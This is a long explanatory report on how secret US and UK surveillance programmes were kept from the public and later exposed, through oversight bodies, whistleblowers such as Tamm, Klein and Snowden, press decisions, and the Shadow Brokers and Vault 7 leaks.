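Section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act of 1984 let ministers give telephone companies secret orders in the interests of national security. GCHQ used such orders to collect communications records in bulk from 2001, as did MI5, the domestic security service, from 2005. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, admitted this to Parliament on 4 November 2015 while presenting a bill to set out the power more clearly in law. Nick Clegg, who had been deputy prime minister until May 2015, wrote the next day that only a "tiny handful" of ministers had known.

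The overseers knew somewhat more than most ministers. Successive interception commissioners, the senior judges who checked the agencies' wiretapping, had known something of the arrangement since the mid-2000s and had inspected part of MI5's use of the data, but they had no formal duty to oversee the orders until 2015.

On 17 October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled on a complaint by Privacy International, a campaign group. It found that the collection had breached the right to privacy until the day May announced it. Nobody could have foreseen the practice from the published law, and oversight had been inadequate. The tribunal considered the regime compatible with that right from the announcement on. In 2018 it also found that foreign secretaries had for years given GCHQ too much freedom to decide what data to demand.

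The ruling gave the public a clear verdict on a practice they already knew about. It came eleven months after the admission and about fifteen years after GCHQ began the practice.

### The CIA's own bulk collection

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs spying that FISA does not cover and the surveillance court does not oversee. On 10 February 2022 Wyden and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat on the same committee, revealed that the CIA had been collecting data in bulk under the order, including some about Americans. They did so by getting the government to declassify a letter they had written ten months earlier.

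The privacy board, which found the problem, began examining the CIA's work under the order in 2015, and its report reached the Senate committee in March 2021. Wyden and Heinrich wrote that until then the CIA had withheld the full extent of the collection even from the committee. An intelligence official disputed this, telling reporters that the committee had known about the collection but not about the tools for storing and searching the data. The board's staff found that when CIA analysts searched for an American, a box on the screen reminded them that they needed a foreign intelligence purpose, but they did not have to write it down.

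Of these cases, this one best shows that overseers can expose a secret programme, because the information came out lawfully and without a leak. But the exposure was only partial, since the CIA blacked out what kind of data it had been collecting and the start date remains unknown.

| Programme | Overseer with early knowledge | Exposure | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone records | Surveillance court, May 2006 | June 2013 | 7.0 |
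| Section 94 | Interception commissioner, mid-2000s | November 2015 | about 10 |
| CIA bulk collection | Senate committee, March 2021 | February 2022 | 0.9 |

The last figure understates the gap. Counted from 2015, when the board started its work, the gap is up to seven years.

### Quiet restraint or enforced silence

Walton's 2009 order is good evidence that overseers can restrain a programme in secret. In October 2011 another surveillance court judge, John Bates, found that the NSA's collection from internet cables under Section 702 picked up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and that its handling of them was unconstitutional. The NSA changed its procedures and deleted older material. The public learned of this in August 2013, as officials tried to reassure people after Snowden's disclosures.

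More recent figures seem to support this reading. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. In an April 2026 report, the privacy board's staff put the agencies' compliance with the targeting rules above 99.8 percent and thought the reforms since 2023 were working, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026).

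The search figures are incomplete. In 2024 Congress required FBI agents to record a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a filtering tool whose searches nobody counted, approved or audited. The department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. The true total for 2024 is therefore unknown and probably can't be established. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, but its account of the tool comes from a declassified court opinion.

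Other declassified documents show worse conduct by the FBI, which searched for information about protesters on the left and right, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The court described the donor search in an April 2022 opinion, which the government published thirteen months later. That was much faster than the release of Walton's order, probably because Congress had required the government in 2015 to review significant opinions for publication.

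On this evidence, overseers are better at changing how an agency runs a programme than at deciding whether the programme should exist. The court corrected the NSA's searches of phone records within months of hearing about them, but it kept renewing the collection, and Congress did not end it until 2015, after two years of public argument. The court also depended on the government to report its own violations.

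### The official channel for employees

An employee who objects to a secret programme can complain legally. Under a 1998 act, anyone in the intelligence agencies with an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law, may take it to an inspector general, who has fourteen days to decide whether it looks credible. If it looks credible, the agency's head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Otherwise, the employee may still approach the committees, but must first ask the agency's head how to do so securely. The complaint goes no further than these officials and committees, who are not allowed to publish it.

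In September 2002 three former NSA officials and a House committee staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste in Trailblazer, an expensive NSA system for analysing intercepted data. The inspector general's classified report of December 2004 supported much of their case. The public got a heavily redacted copy in 2011. By then FBI agents had searched the homes of all four complainants while looking for the source of an unrelated leak, though prosecutors never charged any of them.

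The inspector general channel worked quickly in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting intelligence director held the complaint back, but the inspector general told Congress that it existed, and the text became public 45 days after it was filed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. The complaint was about the president's conduct and, unlike most surveillance programmes, led to a public fight between the parties almost at once.

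A complaint that an employee filed in May 2025 against Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, took far longer to reach Congress. Congressional leaders saw it only in February 2026, around the time the Wall Street Journal reported that it was stuck inside her agency. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless, and officials blamed part of the delay on how highly classified it was.

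### American oversight in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the privacy board. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, and the board needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Two of the Democrats sued and won that May before Judge Walton, who had reprimanded the NSA in 2009. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his view that unrestricted power to fire members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order that summer. The appeal was apparently still open in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side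 with the dismissed members.

Trump also dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025, including the one for the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress thirty days' notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

The privacy board's staff have kept publishing. Their Section 702 report of April 2026 warned that the FBI might now be searching too little. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a BethCLOB report". According to the Cato Institute, Wyden complained that it left out a secret interpretation of the law that he had raised. It would be unfair to call the board a mouthpiece, though, because PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists a staff report that criticises the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism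 threats as lacking rigour and clarity.

The surveillance court and the government have disagreed over the filtering tools since March 2026. In an opinion dated 17 March, the court reportedly found that the FBI had been using another such tool, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. It still approved the programme for another year, and the government appealed. The Justice Department sent the opinion to Congress in April. The public learned the gist from the New York Times on 9 April, 23 days after the ruling.

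Official publication has taken much longer. On 30 April the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Senate committee wrote to ask for the opinion's release within fifteen days. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office, reproduces their letter, which had no effect. A 180-day deadline passed on 13 September. *Senators* (2026) reports that Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, then demanded an explanation by 6 November. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argued that the administration was breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The opinion was still secret in early December.

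Wyden has also hinted at a separate matter. Schneier's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026) reprints part of a March speech in which Wyden described "secret law" affecting Americans' privacy and predicted that people would be stunned at how long it took to come out. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* compares this with his 2011 warning, which proved right. In April, according to the Congressional Record (2026), he said that he had left a classified explanation in a secure room for other senators. The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026) reports that Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, accused him of distorting secrets and warned of "consequences". Wyden's record is a reason to believe that something is there, but his hints don't count as exposure by the standard used for the other programmes.

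Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Renewal had become linked to Trump's choice of an acting intelligence director and his demand for an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026). Collection continues under the court's March approval, which the Brennan Center expects to expire on 17 March 2027. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported that senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to restore the power before the new Congress sits. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill.

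The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. Senator Wyden's office argues that nothing in current law stops agencies from feeding purchased location data into AI systems for mass surveillance. The FBI's director has admitted that the bureau buys such data. Wyden's Government Surveillance Reform Act would restrict these purchases and require warrants to search for Americans under Section 702. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) dismisses it as largely a repackaged 2023 bill, and argues that Congress rejected such proposals in 2024. The bill would limit the data available to an AI system, but an overseer would still need to find out what the agency was doing with that data.

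Letting Section 702 expire might not bring more oversight. Without it, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. But in June, Cotton and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for work on an executive order that could fill the gap "if necessary". The court might never review surveillance under such an order, just as it did not review the CIA's bulk collection.

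## Insiders who gave secrets to the press

Employees who distrust the official channels, or have tried them without result, sometimes go to a journalist. This exposes a programme only if somebody with access objects to it and finds a reporter, and an editor agrees to publish. An editor received the story of the warrantless wiretapping three years after it began in 2001, and did not publish it for another fourteen months.

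### Thomas Tamm and "the program"

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court approval, and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. The programme was codenamed Stellar Wind. NSA's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), a history by the agency's inspector general, describes how three telephone companies agreed within days to help. Together they had access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States.

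Even people who worked on Stellar Wind often could not judge whether it was legal. Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel refused to let NSA operations staff read Bush's authorisation, and some of them broke its terms without knowing it. The White House kept the inspector general out until August 2002.

Thomas Tamm was a Justice Department lawyer from a family of senior FBI officials. In 2003 he joined the office that applied to the surveillance court for wiretaps. He had no clearance for Stellar Wind and never learned how it worked, but he noticed odd paperwork. *The Fed Who Blew the Whistle* (Isikoff, 2008), a *Newsweek* cover story, reports that some applications followed a separate track, which the staff called "the program". Only the Attorney General could sign these, and only the court's chief judge could approve them. The separate track probably existed because the chief judges had insisted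 on knowing when an application used intelligence from Stellar Wind, but it also showed every lawyer in the office that something was being kept secret.

Tamm asked a senior colleague what the program was. By his account, she told him to drop the subject and said she assumed the program was illegal. Some weeks later, a deputy head of the office told him that the chief judge had objected and that the Attorney General might be indicted.

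Tamm told a former colleague on the Senate Judiciary Committee staff about his worries and asked her to find out whether Congress knew. In Frontline's *Thomas Tamm*, a 2013 interview, he recalled that she later refused to tell him anything and warned him that things often end badly for whistleblowers. He doesn't seem to have made a formal complaint. Frances Townsend, who had once run his office, told *Newsweek* that legal channels existed for such complaints and that going to the press was dangerous. But a formal complaint would probably have ended up with people who already knew about the programme. The leaders of the intelligence committees had known since October 2001, and one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, had sent Cheney a letter of concern in 2003.

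In the spring of 2004 Tamm called *The New York Times* from a pay phone in a subway station.

More powerful officials objected at about the same time. In March 2004 James Comey, the deputy attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, threatened to resign over the legality of parts of Stellar Wind. Bush gave way on the bulk collection of internet records. The NSA stopped collecting them, then resumed less than four months later, once the surveillance court had approved it. Comey and Mueller did not go public, and by the end of the year Comey was asking the *Times* not to publish.

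### Fourteen months at *The New York Times*

Tamm had called Eric Lichtblau, who covered the Justice Department. Lichtblau's colleague James Risen was hearing about the wiretapping from people who knew much more. Risen recalls in *The Biggest Secret* (The Intercept, 2018) that one source hinted for months at a secret too big to discuss, then described it in ten minutes on a doorstep in late summer 2004. A second source explained how the NSA tapped the switches that carry international traffic.

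Tamm helped the reporters understand what the Justice Department was doing with the results. Isikoff credits him with the key role in tipping off the *Times*, but Risen's account suggests that the paper would have found the story without him. The published article, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *James Risen and Eric Lichtblau*, drew on nearly a dozen current and former officials. Russell Tice, whom the NSA had dismissed in 2005, told ABC News the month after it was published that he was one of them. Most of the others have stayed anonymous.

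The reporters had a draft by October 2004. Risen read the opening by phone to Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, who gasped and said that whatever the agency was doing was legal and effective. Within days Hayden asked Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, not to run the story. Bill Keller, the executive editor, decided shortly before the presidential election to hold it. In December Taubman rejected a reworked version. Hayden had invited him to NSA headquarters to meet the people running the programme, and Keller later said that such access, along with a warning that lives were at risk, had influenced the paper.

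Risen then put the story into a book due out in January 2006. When the editors learned this, they reopened talks with the administration. Officials assured them that the NSA was collecting only records of calls and emails, and needed a warrant for their contents. That was false, and Keller said he began to change his mind when he realised it. Bush warned the paper's publisher in the Oval Office that he would have blood on his hands. The *Times* published on 16 December 2005, soon after Lichtblau heard that the White House had considered asking a court to block publication.

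Keller's public explanation was that further reporting had revealed deep divisions in the administration over the president's authority. *Times* journalists told NPR (2005) that the approaching book had forced the editors to act. Both reasons are plausible, but much of the research was complete before the 2004 election, and without the book the editors would have had no deadline. Risen had little hope of taking the story elsewhere. A senior editor at another national news organisation told him that the organisation would never publish a story if the White House objected on national security grounds.

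The wiretapping had stayed secret for 4.2 years, including more than a year in which the newspaper held the story. Bush confirmed the interception of calls and emails a day after the article appeared, in a radio address on 17 December, but did not acknowledge the bulk collection of phone records. According to the NSA's general counsel, the article made one of the telephone companies nervous, and it asked for a court order to protect it. This led to the surveillance court's secret order of May 2006, which put the collection of phone records, also part of Stellar Wind, on a firmer legal footing.

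### Mark Klein's wiring documents

On 20 January 2006 a retired AT&T technician named Mark Klein rang the doorbell of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco. According to EFF's obituary of Klein, he had read about the wiretapping in the *Times* and realised that he had seen how it was done.

Klein had worked in an AT&T building on Folsom Street, where he maintained the links between the company's network and the rest of the internet. Cohn writes in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’* that Klein found fibre-optic cables running from the seventh floor down to a cabinet on the sixth, where a splitter made two copies of everything passing through. One copy went on to its destination and the other went into Room 641A, which only people with NSA clearances could enter. Klein had no such clearance, but he worked with the man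 who did, and he had kept AT&T's documents about the wiring.

Cohn, then EFF's legal director, had heard from other people in the industry about mass surveillance, but none would go on the record. Klein's papers gave EFF evidence it could put before a judge. Klein also offered them to the *Los Angeles Times*, which did not publish. Its editor, Dean Baquet, had spoken to Hayden and another senior official about the story. Baquet later said that government pressure had played no part in the decision and that his staff could not work out what the documents showed.

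Klein could prove that AT&T was copying traffic into a locked room, but not what the NSA did with it there. A federal judge let EFF's lawsuit against AT&T go ahead in July 2006. Two years later Congress gave the telephone companies retroactive immunity, and in 2009 the judge dismissed the case.

### What Snowden could reach

Edward Snowden had worked for the CIA and then for private contractors. From 2012 he worked for Dell as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. Administrators keep shared computers running, so they can often open and copy files they don't need to read for their work. After the attacks of 2001, the agencies had also put far more material on internal networks so that analysts could find it. In spring 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and he later said he took the job to get access to more documents. The House Intelligence Committee's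 *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that he took 1.5 million documents. Journalists have published a small fraction of that number.

Snowden and the NSA disagree about whether he raised his concerns internally. He says he told more than ten officials. The NSA said it had found no complaint from him, and released one email from April 2013 in which he asked its lawyers whether executive orders could override laws. He had reason to doubt that complaining would help. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had assisted the inspector general's inquiry into Trailblazer, later gave information to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter and faced Espionage Act charges for keeping classified papers. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a lesson. The protection against reprisals that President Barack Obama had ordered for intelligence employees in 2012 did not cover contractors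 such as Snowden.

Edward Snowden nearly failed to reach a journalist. In December 2012 he wrote anonymously to Glenn Greenwald, a columnist at *The Guardian*, and asked him to install encryption software, but Greenwald did not get round to it. Snowden then turned to the filmmaker Laura Poitras, who brought in Barton Gellman of *The Washington Post* and later Greenwald. Snowden avoided *The New York Times* because it had held back the wiretapping story. The Intercept (2014) quotes Dean Baquet, by then the paper's executive editor, calling its exclusion "really painful".

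Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and met Greenwald and Poitras there on 3 June. *The Guardian* published its first story two days later, after giving the White House a few hours to respond.

### Phone records, PRISM and BULLRUN

That first story reproduced a surveillance court order of 25 April 2013. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA the records of all its customers' calls, every day for three months. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged the collection on 6 June.

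The *Post* and *The Guardian* reported on PRISM on the same day. Under this programme, the NSA uses Section 702 to obtain emails, chats and files from American internet companies. An internal presentation named nine of them, starting with Microsoft on 11 September 2007. An analyst picks a foreign target's email address or other identifier, the FBI sends it to the company, and the company must hand over the account's communications. One slide described collection "directly from the servers", and both papers at first took this to mean that the NSA could access the companies' servers whenever it wanted. The companies denied this, and later official accounts supported their denials. Both newspapers withheld most of the slides.

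The NSA's campaign to defeat encryption, which it called BULLRUN, began around 2000 and became public on 5 September 2013, in articles by *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. The *Times* had received its documents from *The Guardian*, whose staff in London had been pressured into destroying their own copies while GCHQ officials watched. The agency stole keys, persuaded companies to leave weaknesses in their products and influenced the standards that engineers rely on. Intelligence officials asked the newsrooms not to publish. The newsrooms published anyway but left out some details. They could not name the companies involved because the NSA restricted access to those names more tightly, and the documents did not contain them.

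In each case, some of the information was already public. USA Today had described the database of phone records in May 2006. *Newsweek* reported in December 2008 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone and email records on a vast scale. In *Domestic surveillance and warrantless wiretaps*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Blaze (2008) described that part as more interesting than the story about Tamm. The reporting was slightly wrong, because it linked Comey's rebellion to phone records, while the NSA's history shows that it concerned internet records. In January 2009 the surveillance court's appeal panel published a ruling against an unnamed company that had resisted orders to hand over its customers' communications. The company was Yahoo, one of the nine on the PRISM slides.

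The early warning about encryption concerned random numbers, which encryption needs to be unpredictable. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a new way to generate them, called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007 two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen two constants in the standard could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number could predict the generator's later output after seeing about 32 bytes. Crypto AG's rigged machines had worked on much the same principle. Shumow and Ferguson could not show that anybody held the secret number, and the standard stayed in use until the BULLRUN articles prompted NIST to advise against it.

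| Programme | Start | Earlier report | Published with documents | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phone records | October 2001 | May 2006 | June 2013 | 11.7 |
| PRISM | September 2007 | January 2009, company unnamed | June 2013 | 5.7 |
| BULLRUN | about 2000 | 2007, a suspicion only | September 2013 | about 13 |

On a strict reading, USA Today's story counts as exposing the collection of phone records, so the delay falls to 4.6 years and the 2013 disclosures become confirmation. The earlier reports on PRISM and BULLRUN were too vague to count as exposure.

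### Why the court order settled what USA Today could not

USA Today's story relied on unnamed sources. When companies disputed it, the government would not say who was right, and readers could not check for themselves. In 2013 anyone could read the order, including the names of the judge and the company, and Clapper confirmed it within about a day.

Documents are not always necessary. The 2005 story rested almost entirely on what people said, and it succeeded because it had many sources and the president confirmed it. Klein found that having documents is not always enough. The Verizon order was unusually strong evidence because it came from the court that had approved the programme and left little room for another explanation.

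The disclosure also helped people outside government challenge surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702, by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the NSA was intercepting their messages. An earlier case against the 2001 wiretapping had failed on appeal for a similar reason. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary, so once the order was public, the ACLU could show that the NSA had its records. It sued six days after the first story.

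The leaked papers also contained details that officials' own accounts had left out. In 2009, the inspectors general of several agencies had published an unclassified report on Bush's surveillance programme. Sanchez, a researcher at the Cato Institute, pointed out in July 2013 that the classified NSA draft leaked by Snowden described the programme's origins and changes far more completely than that report.

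### Courts and Congress after 2013

In December 2013 one federal judge found the collection of phone records probably unconstitutional, while another found it lawful. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York sided with the American Civil Liberties Union, ruling that Congress had never authorised the collection. An appeals court in California reached a similar conclusion in September 2020, in the case of four Somali immigrants convicted of funding terrorists. Officials had publicly cited the case as a success for the programme. The judges upheld the convictions but found the officials' statements inconsistent with the classified record.

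Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June 2015. It ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November and left the records with the telephone companies, which had to search them when the surveillance court approved a specific number or other term. The law also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. The NSA stopped using the reduced system in early 2019, after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to, and the power lapsed in 2020.

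PRISM continued after it was exposed. Appeals courts upheld the collection of foreigners' messages under Section 702 in 2016 and 2019, and Congress renewed the law in 2018 and 2024. The 2015 act did not address weakened encryption. Exposure changed the programme that had covered nearly all Americans and was hardest to defend as useful, but had much less effect on programmes aimed at foreigners.

### What speaking cost

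Before the mid-2000s the FBI rarely caught anyone for talking to reporters. Files that Risen obtained during his own legal fight show that agents opened cases over his stories, gave the cases codenames such as BRAIN STORM, and closed them for lack of a suspect. Bush's order to find the sources of the wiretapping story started a much more determined search. The Obama administration then prosecuted more leak cases than all previous administrations combined.

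Tamm was never charged with a crime, but the investigation disrupted his life for years. Eighteen FBI agents searched his house on 1 August 2007, while his wife and children were at home. He turned down a plea deal, left the department and fell more than $30,000 into debt. Prosecutors told his lawyer in April 2011 that the case was over. The body that disciplines Washington lawyers had opened its own case in 2009 but did not file charges until December 2015, The Intercept reported the following month. The D.C. Court of Appeals ended that case with a public censure in *In re Thomas M. Tamm* (2016), and accepted that his only aim had been to make the government obey the law.

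Others fared worse. Drake faced up to 35 years in prison before the main charges collapsed in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, was sentenced to three and a half years in 2015 for giving Risen information about a bungled operation against Iran. Risen spent about seven years resisting demands to testify. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in 2018 for sending *The Intercept* a single report on Russian hacking. Investigators found her quickly because NSA records showed that only six people had printed it. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who leaked hacking tools, received the longest sentence, 40 years, though part of it was for possessing images of child abuse.

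Prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act, which has no public-interest defence for leakers. He has lived in Russia since then and became a citizen in 2022.

The threat of prosecution frightened some people. When Risen and Lichtblau visited one official at home in December 2004, he berated them and shut the door. It is harder to tell how many exposures the threat prevented, because people who stay silent leave no record. Drake's prosecution did not deter Snowden, who may have learned from it to take documents and leave the country before speaking.

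### How many people stayed silent

According to the inspector general's draft, more than 500 people had clearance for Stellar Wind by June 2002. By January 2007 the NSA had cleared 3,033. Of these, 1,936 worked at the NSA, 467 at the FBI, 460 at the CIA, 64 in the Justice Department, 60 in Congress and 14 at the surveillance court.

Nearly a dozen officials spoke to the *Times*. Even if all had been cleared, they would be about 2 percent of the 500 and less than half a percent of the 3,033. At least two companies refused the NSA's requests for help, and neither is known to have told the public before the *Times* did.

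The headcount of 3,033 can mislead. Until 2005 one level of clearance covered only the fact that the programme existed, so many of those counted had little to disclose. The count also leaves out Tamm, who saw the programme's effect on paperwork, and Klein, who saw its cables. Neither had sworn to keep this particular secret. An agency that counts only cleared staff will underestimate how many people could reveal a programme.

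Snowden is the only person known to have given the PRISM slides to a journalist, though a great many others must have seen them, since the NSA used them for training. About 1.4 million people held top secret clearances in October 2012, a third of them contractors. Far fewer could reach the NSA's internal network, but they still numbered in the thousands.

Peter Swire, a member of the panel that reviewed surveillance for Obama, predicts in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that leaks will come sooner. He argues that newspapers can no longer suppress a story as the *Times* did, because a source can post files online. He also found that intelligence agencies now depend on technical staff who may not share their values. None of the intelligence officials he spoke to regarded Snowden as a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that over 90 percent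 of its employees did. The first argument seems stronger. Between 2004 and 2013, editors did lose much of their power to delay stories, but sympathy for Snowden in Silicon Valley does not show that people there would risk prison to leak secrets themselves.

### The dispute over harm

The government's case against Snowden is that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. *Congressional report slams Snowden* (Riechmann, 2016) reports that the House Intelligence Committee found that the vast majority of the documents concerned defence secrets, and concluded that he had done "tremendous damage" to national security. The committee cited a Defense Department review that was still tracking 13 high-risk issues in 2016. Eight of them concerned military capabilities, and American troops would be in greater danger if Russia or China had the information. The committee also asserted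 that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow.

Some of Edward Snowden's disclosures are hard to defend as whistleblowing. In Hong Kong he told a local newspaper about NSA hacking of computers there and in mainland China, which is the kind of foreign spying the agency exists to do.

Snowden denies giving anything to Russia and says he kept no documents after handing them to journalists in Hong Kong. The committee's warning about troops is conditional, and the public version of its report blacks out much of the evidence on Russia, so outsiders cannot check the most serious claims. Michael Rogers, who took over the NSA in 2014, said that summer that some terrorist groups had changed how they communicated, but he declined to call the damage catastrophic.

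Officials had also predicted grave harm in 2005 if the *Times* reported on the wiretapping. They called it the crown jewel of counterterrorism and misinformed the paper's editors about what it did. In February 2014 Clapper told *The Daily Beast* that the government should have been open about the phone records programme from the start, and that the public would probably have accepted it. Eric Holder, who was Attorney General when prosecutors charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate but should still come home and face punishment.

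## Stolen hacking tools published in bulk: the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7

In 2016 and 2017, the NSA and the CIA each lost a large collection of hacking tools to people who published far more freely than the journalists working with Snowden's documents. An anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools online, including working exploits. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, released the CIA's files under the name Vault 7.

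### The Shadow Brokers

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in mid-August 2016. They posted a sample of tools, many of them for breaking into the firewalls that protect large networks, and offered the rest to the highest bidder. They said they had taken the tools from the Equation Group, a name the security company Kaspersky had given to an unusually skilled team of hackers. Researchers widely believe that the Equation Group is Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit.

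At first outsiders could not tell whether the files were genuine. Within a week, The Intercept confirmed that they were by checking them against Snowden's archive. In an unpublished manual from the archive, the NSA instructed staff to mark one piece of malware with a particular 16-character string, and the same string appeared in the leaked code.

On 31 October the Shadow Brokers published a list of servers in 49 countries that they said the Equation Group had hacked. On 8 April 2017 they released the password to encrypted files they had posted the previous summer. The most damaging release came on 14 April. It contained close to 300 megabytes of material, including exploits for most versions of Windows, according to Snopes (2017). In September the group was still trying to make money, asking nearly $4 million for two releases a month, according to a headline listed by Malpedia, a reference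 library on malware.

More than ten years after the first release, nobody has publicly established who took the tools. In October 2016, the Washington Post named Harold Martin as the lead suspect. He had worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, Snowden's last employer, and had supported Tailored Access Operations from 2012 to 2015. Investigators accused him of taking about 50 terabytes of NSA data. He pleaded guilty to keeping secret material and was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019. But prosecutors never showed that the Shadow Brokers got anything from him, and the group kept posting messages signed with its cryptographic key while he was in custody.

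Many experts suspect that Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers. Schneier (2021) wrote in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* that the thieves were probably hackers linked to the Russian government. Snowden read the first release as a warning to Washington, which was then considering how to respond to the hacking of the Democratic Party. The timing fits his reading, but the public evidence is circumstantial. David Aitel, a former NSA employee, said in 2019 that "anything could be true".

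The Shadow Brokers knew more than they could have learned from the code alone. In April 2017 they named Jake Williams, a security expert who had blogged about the leaks, as a former member of Tailored Access Operations. He had never disclosed that job, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, reprinted from The New York Times. An insider could have known this, and so could a foreign intelligence service that had been watching the unit.

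### Joshua Schulte's copy of the CIA archives

The Vault 7 theft is much better documented, because prosecutors had to prove it in court. Joshua Schulte wrote software for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence from 2012 to 2016 and helped administer its development servers for part of that time. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April he gave himself back control of a project he had lost in the move. His managers noticed, warned him and decided to take administrator rights away from all the developers.

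They missed a session that he had secretly left open on one server. On 20 April, after the other developers had gone home, Schulte used that session to break into the backups and copy the centre's development archives. He then restored the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer and had wiped its drives by 5 May.

WikiLeaks began publishing on 7 March 2017, 321 days after the theft, and made 26 releases by November. It said its source wanted a public debate about cyberweapons. Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA for how it had treated him, and the quarrels of that spring make their version more convincing. Nothing in their account suggests that he had objected to how the agency used its tools. An agency might avoid leakers like Tamm, Klein and Snowden by staying within the law or hiring people who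 share its values, but neither precaution would have stopped Schulte.

The FBI interviewed Schulte within weeks of the first release, but convicting him took five years. In March 2020 a jury found him guilty of lying to the FBI and of contempt of court but could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him of the theft and the leak in July 2022. Of his 40-year sentence, 400 months were for the leak and related crimes and 80 months were for the images of child abuse. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press compares this with the case of Chelsea Manning, a soldier whom a military court sentenced to 35 years for an earlier leak to WikiLeaks. President Obama cut Manning's sentence to about seven years.

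### What the CIA's task force admitted

The CIA set up a task force to find out how it had lost the tools. The *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report*, dated 17 October 2017, called day-to-day security at the centre "woefully lax". The development network had no system for monitoring what users did and no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. Staff shared administrator passwords, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The network had nevertheless passed the agency's security certification.

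Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments either. A single unhappy programmer at the CIA's hacking centre could reach work from across the organisation, whereas only one manager at a time had run SHAMROCK. Managers had reason to allow this, since developers work faster when they can reuse each other's code. The task force thought the centre had put building new tools ahead of protecting existing ones.

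Without monitoring, the investigators could not tell how much Schulte had taken, and they estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. Another reason was that WikiLeaks had published old versions of tools when the folder contained newer ones that were easier to use. The Department of Justice later described the loss as the centre's entire development archives, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement. The task force was writing early in the investigation and called its conclusions educated assumptions.

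The most important admission is that the CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, at the same time as everybody else. If a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computers that operational units ran outside the central IT department.

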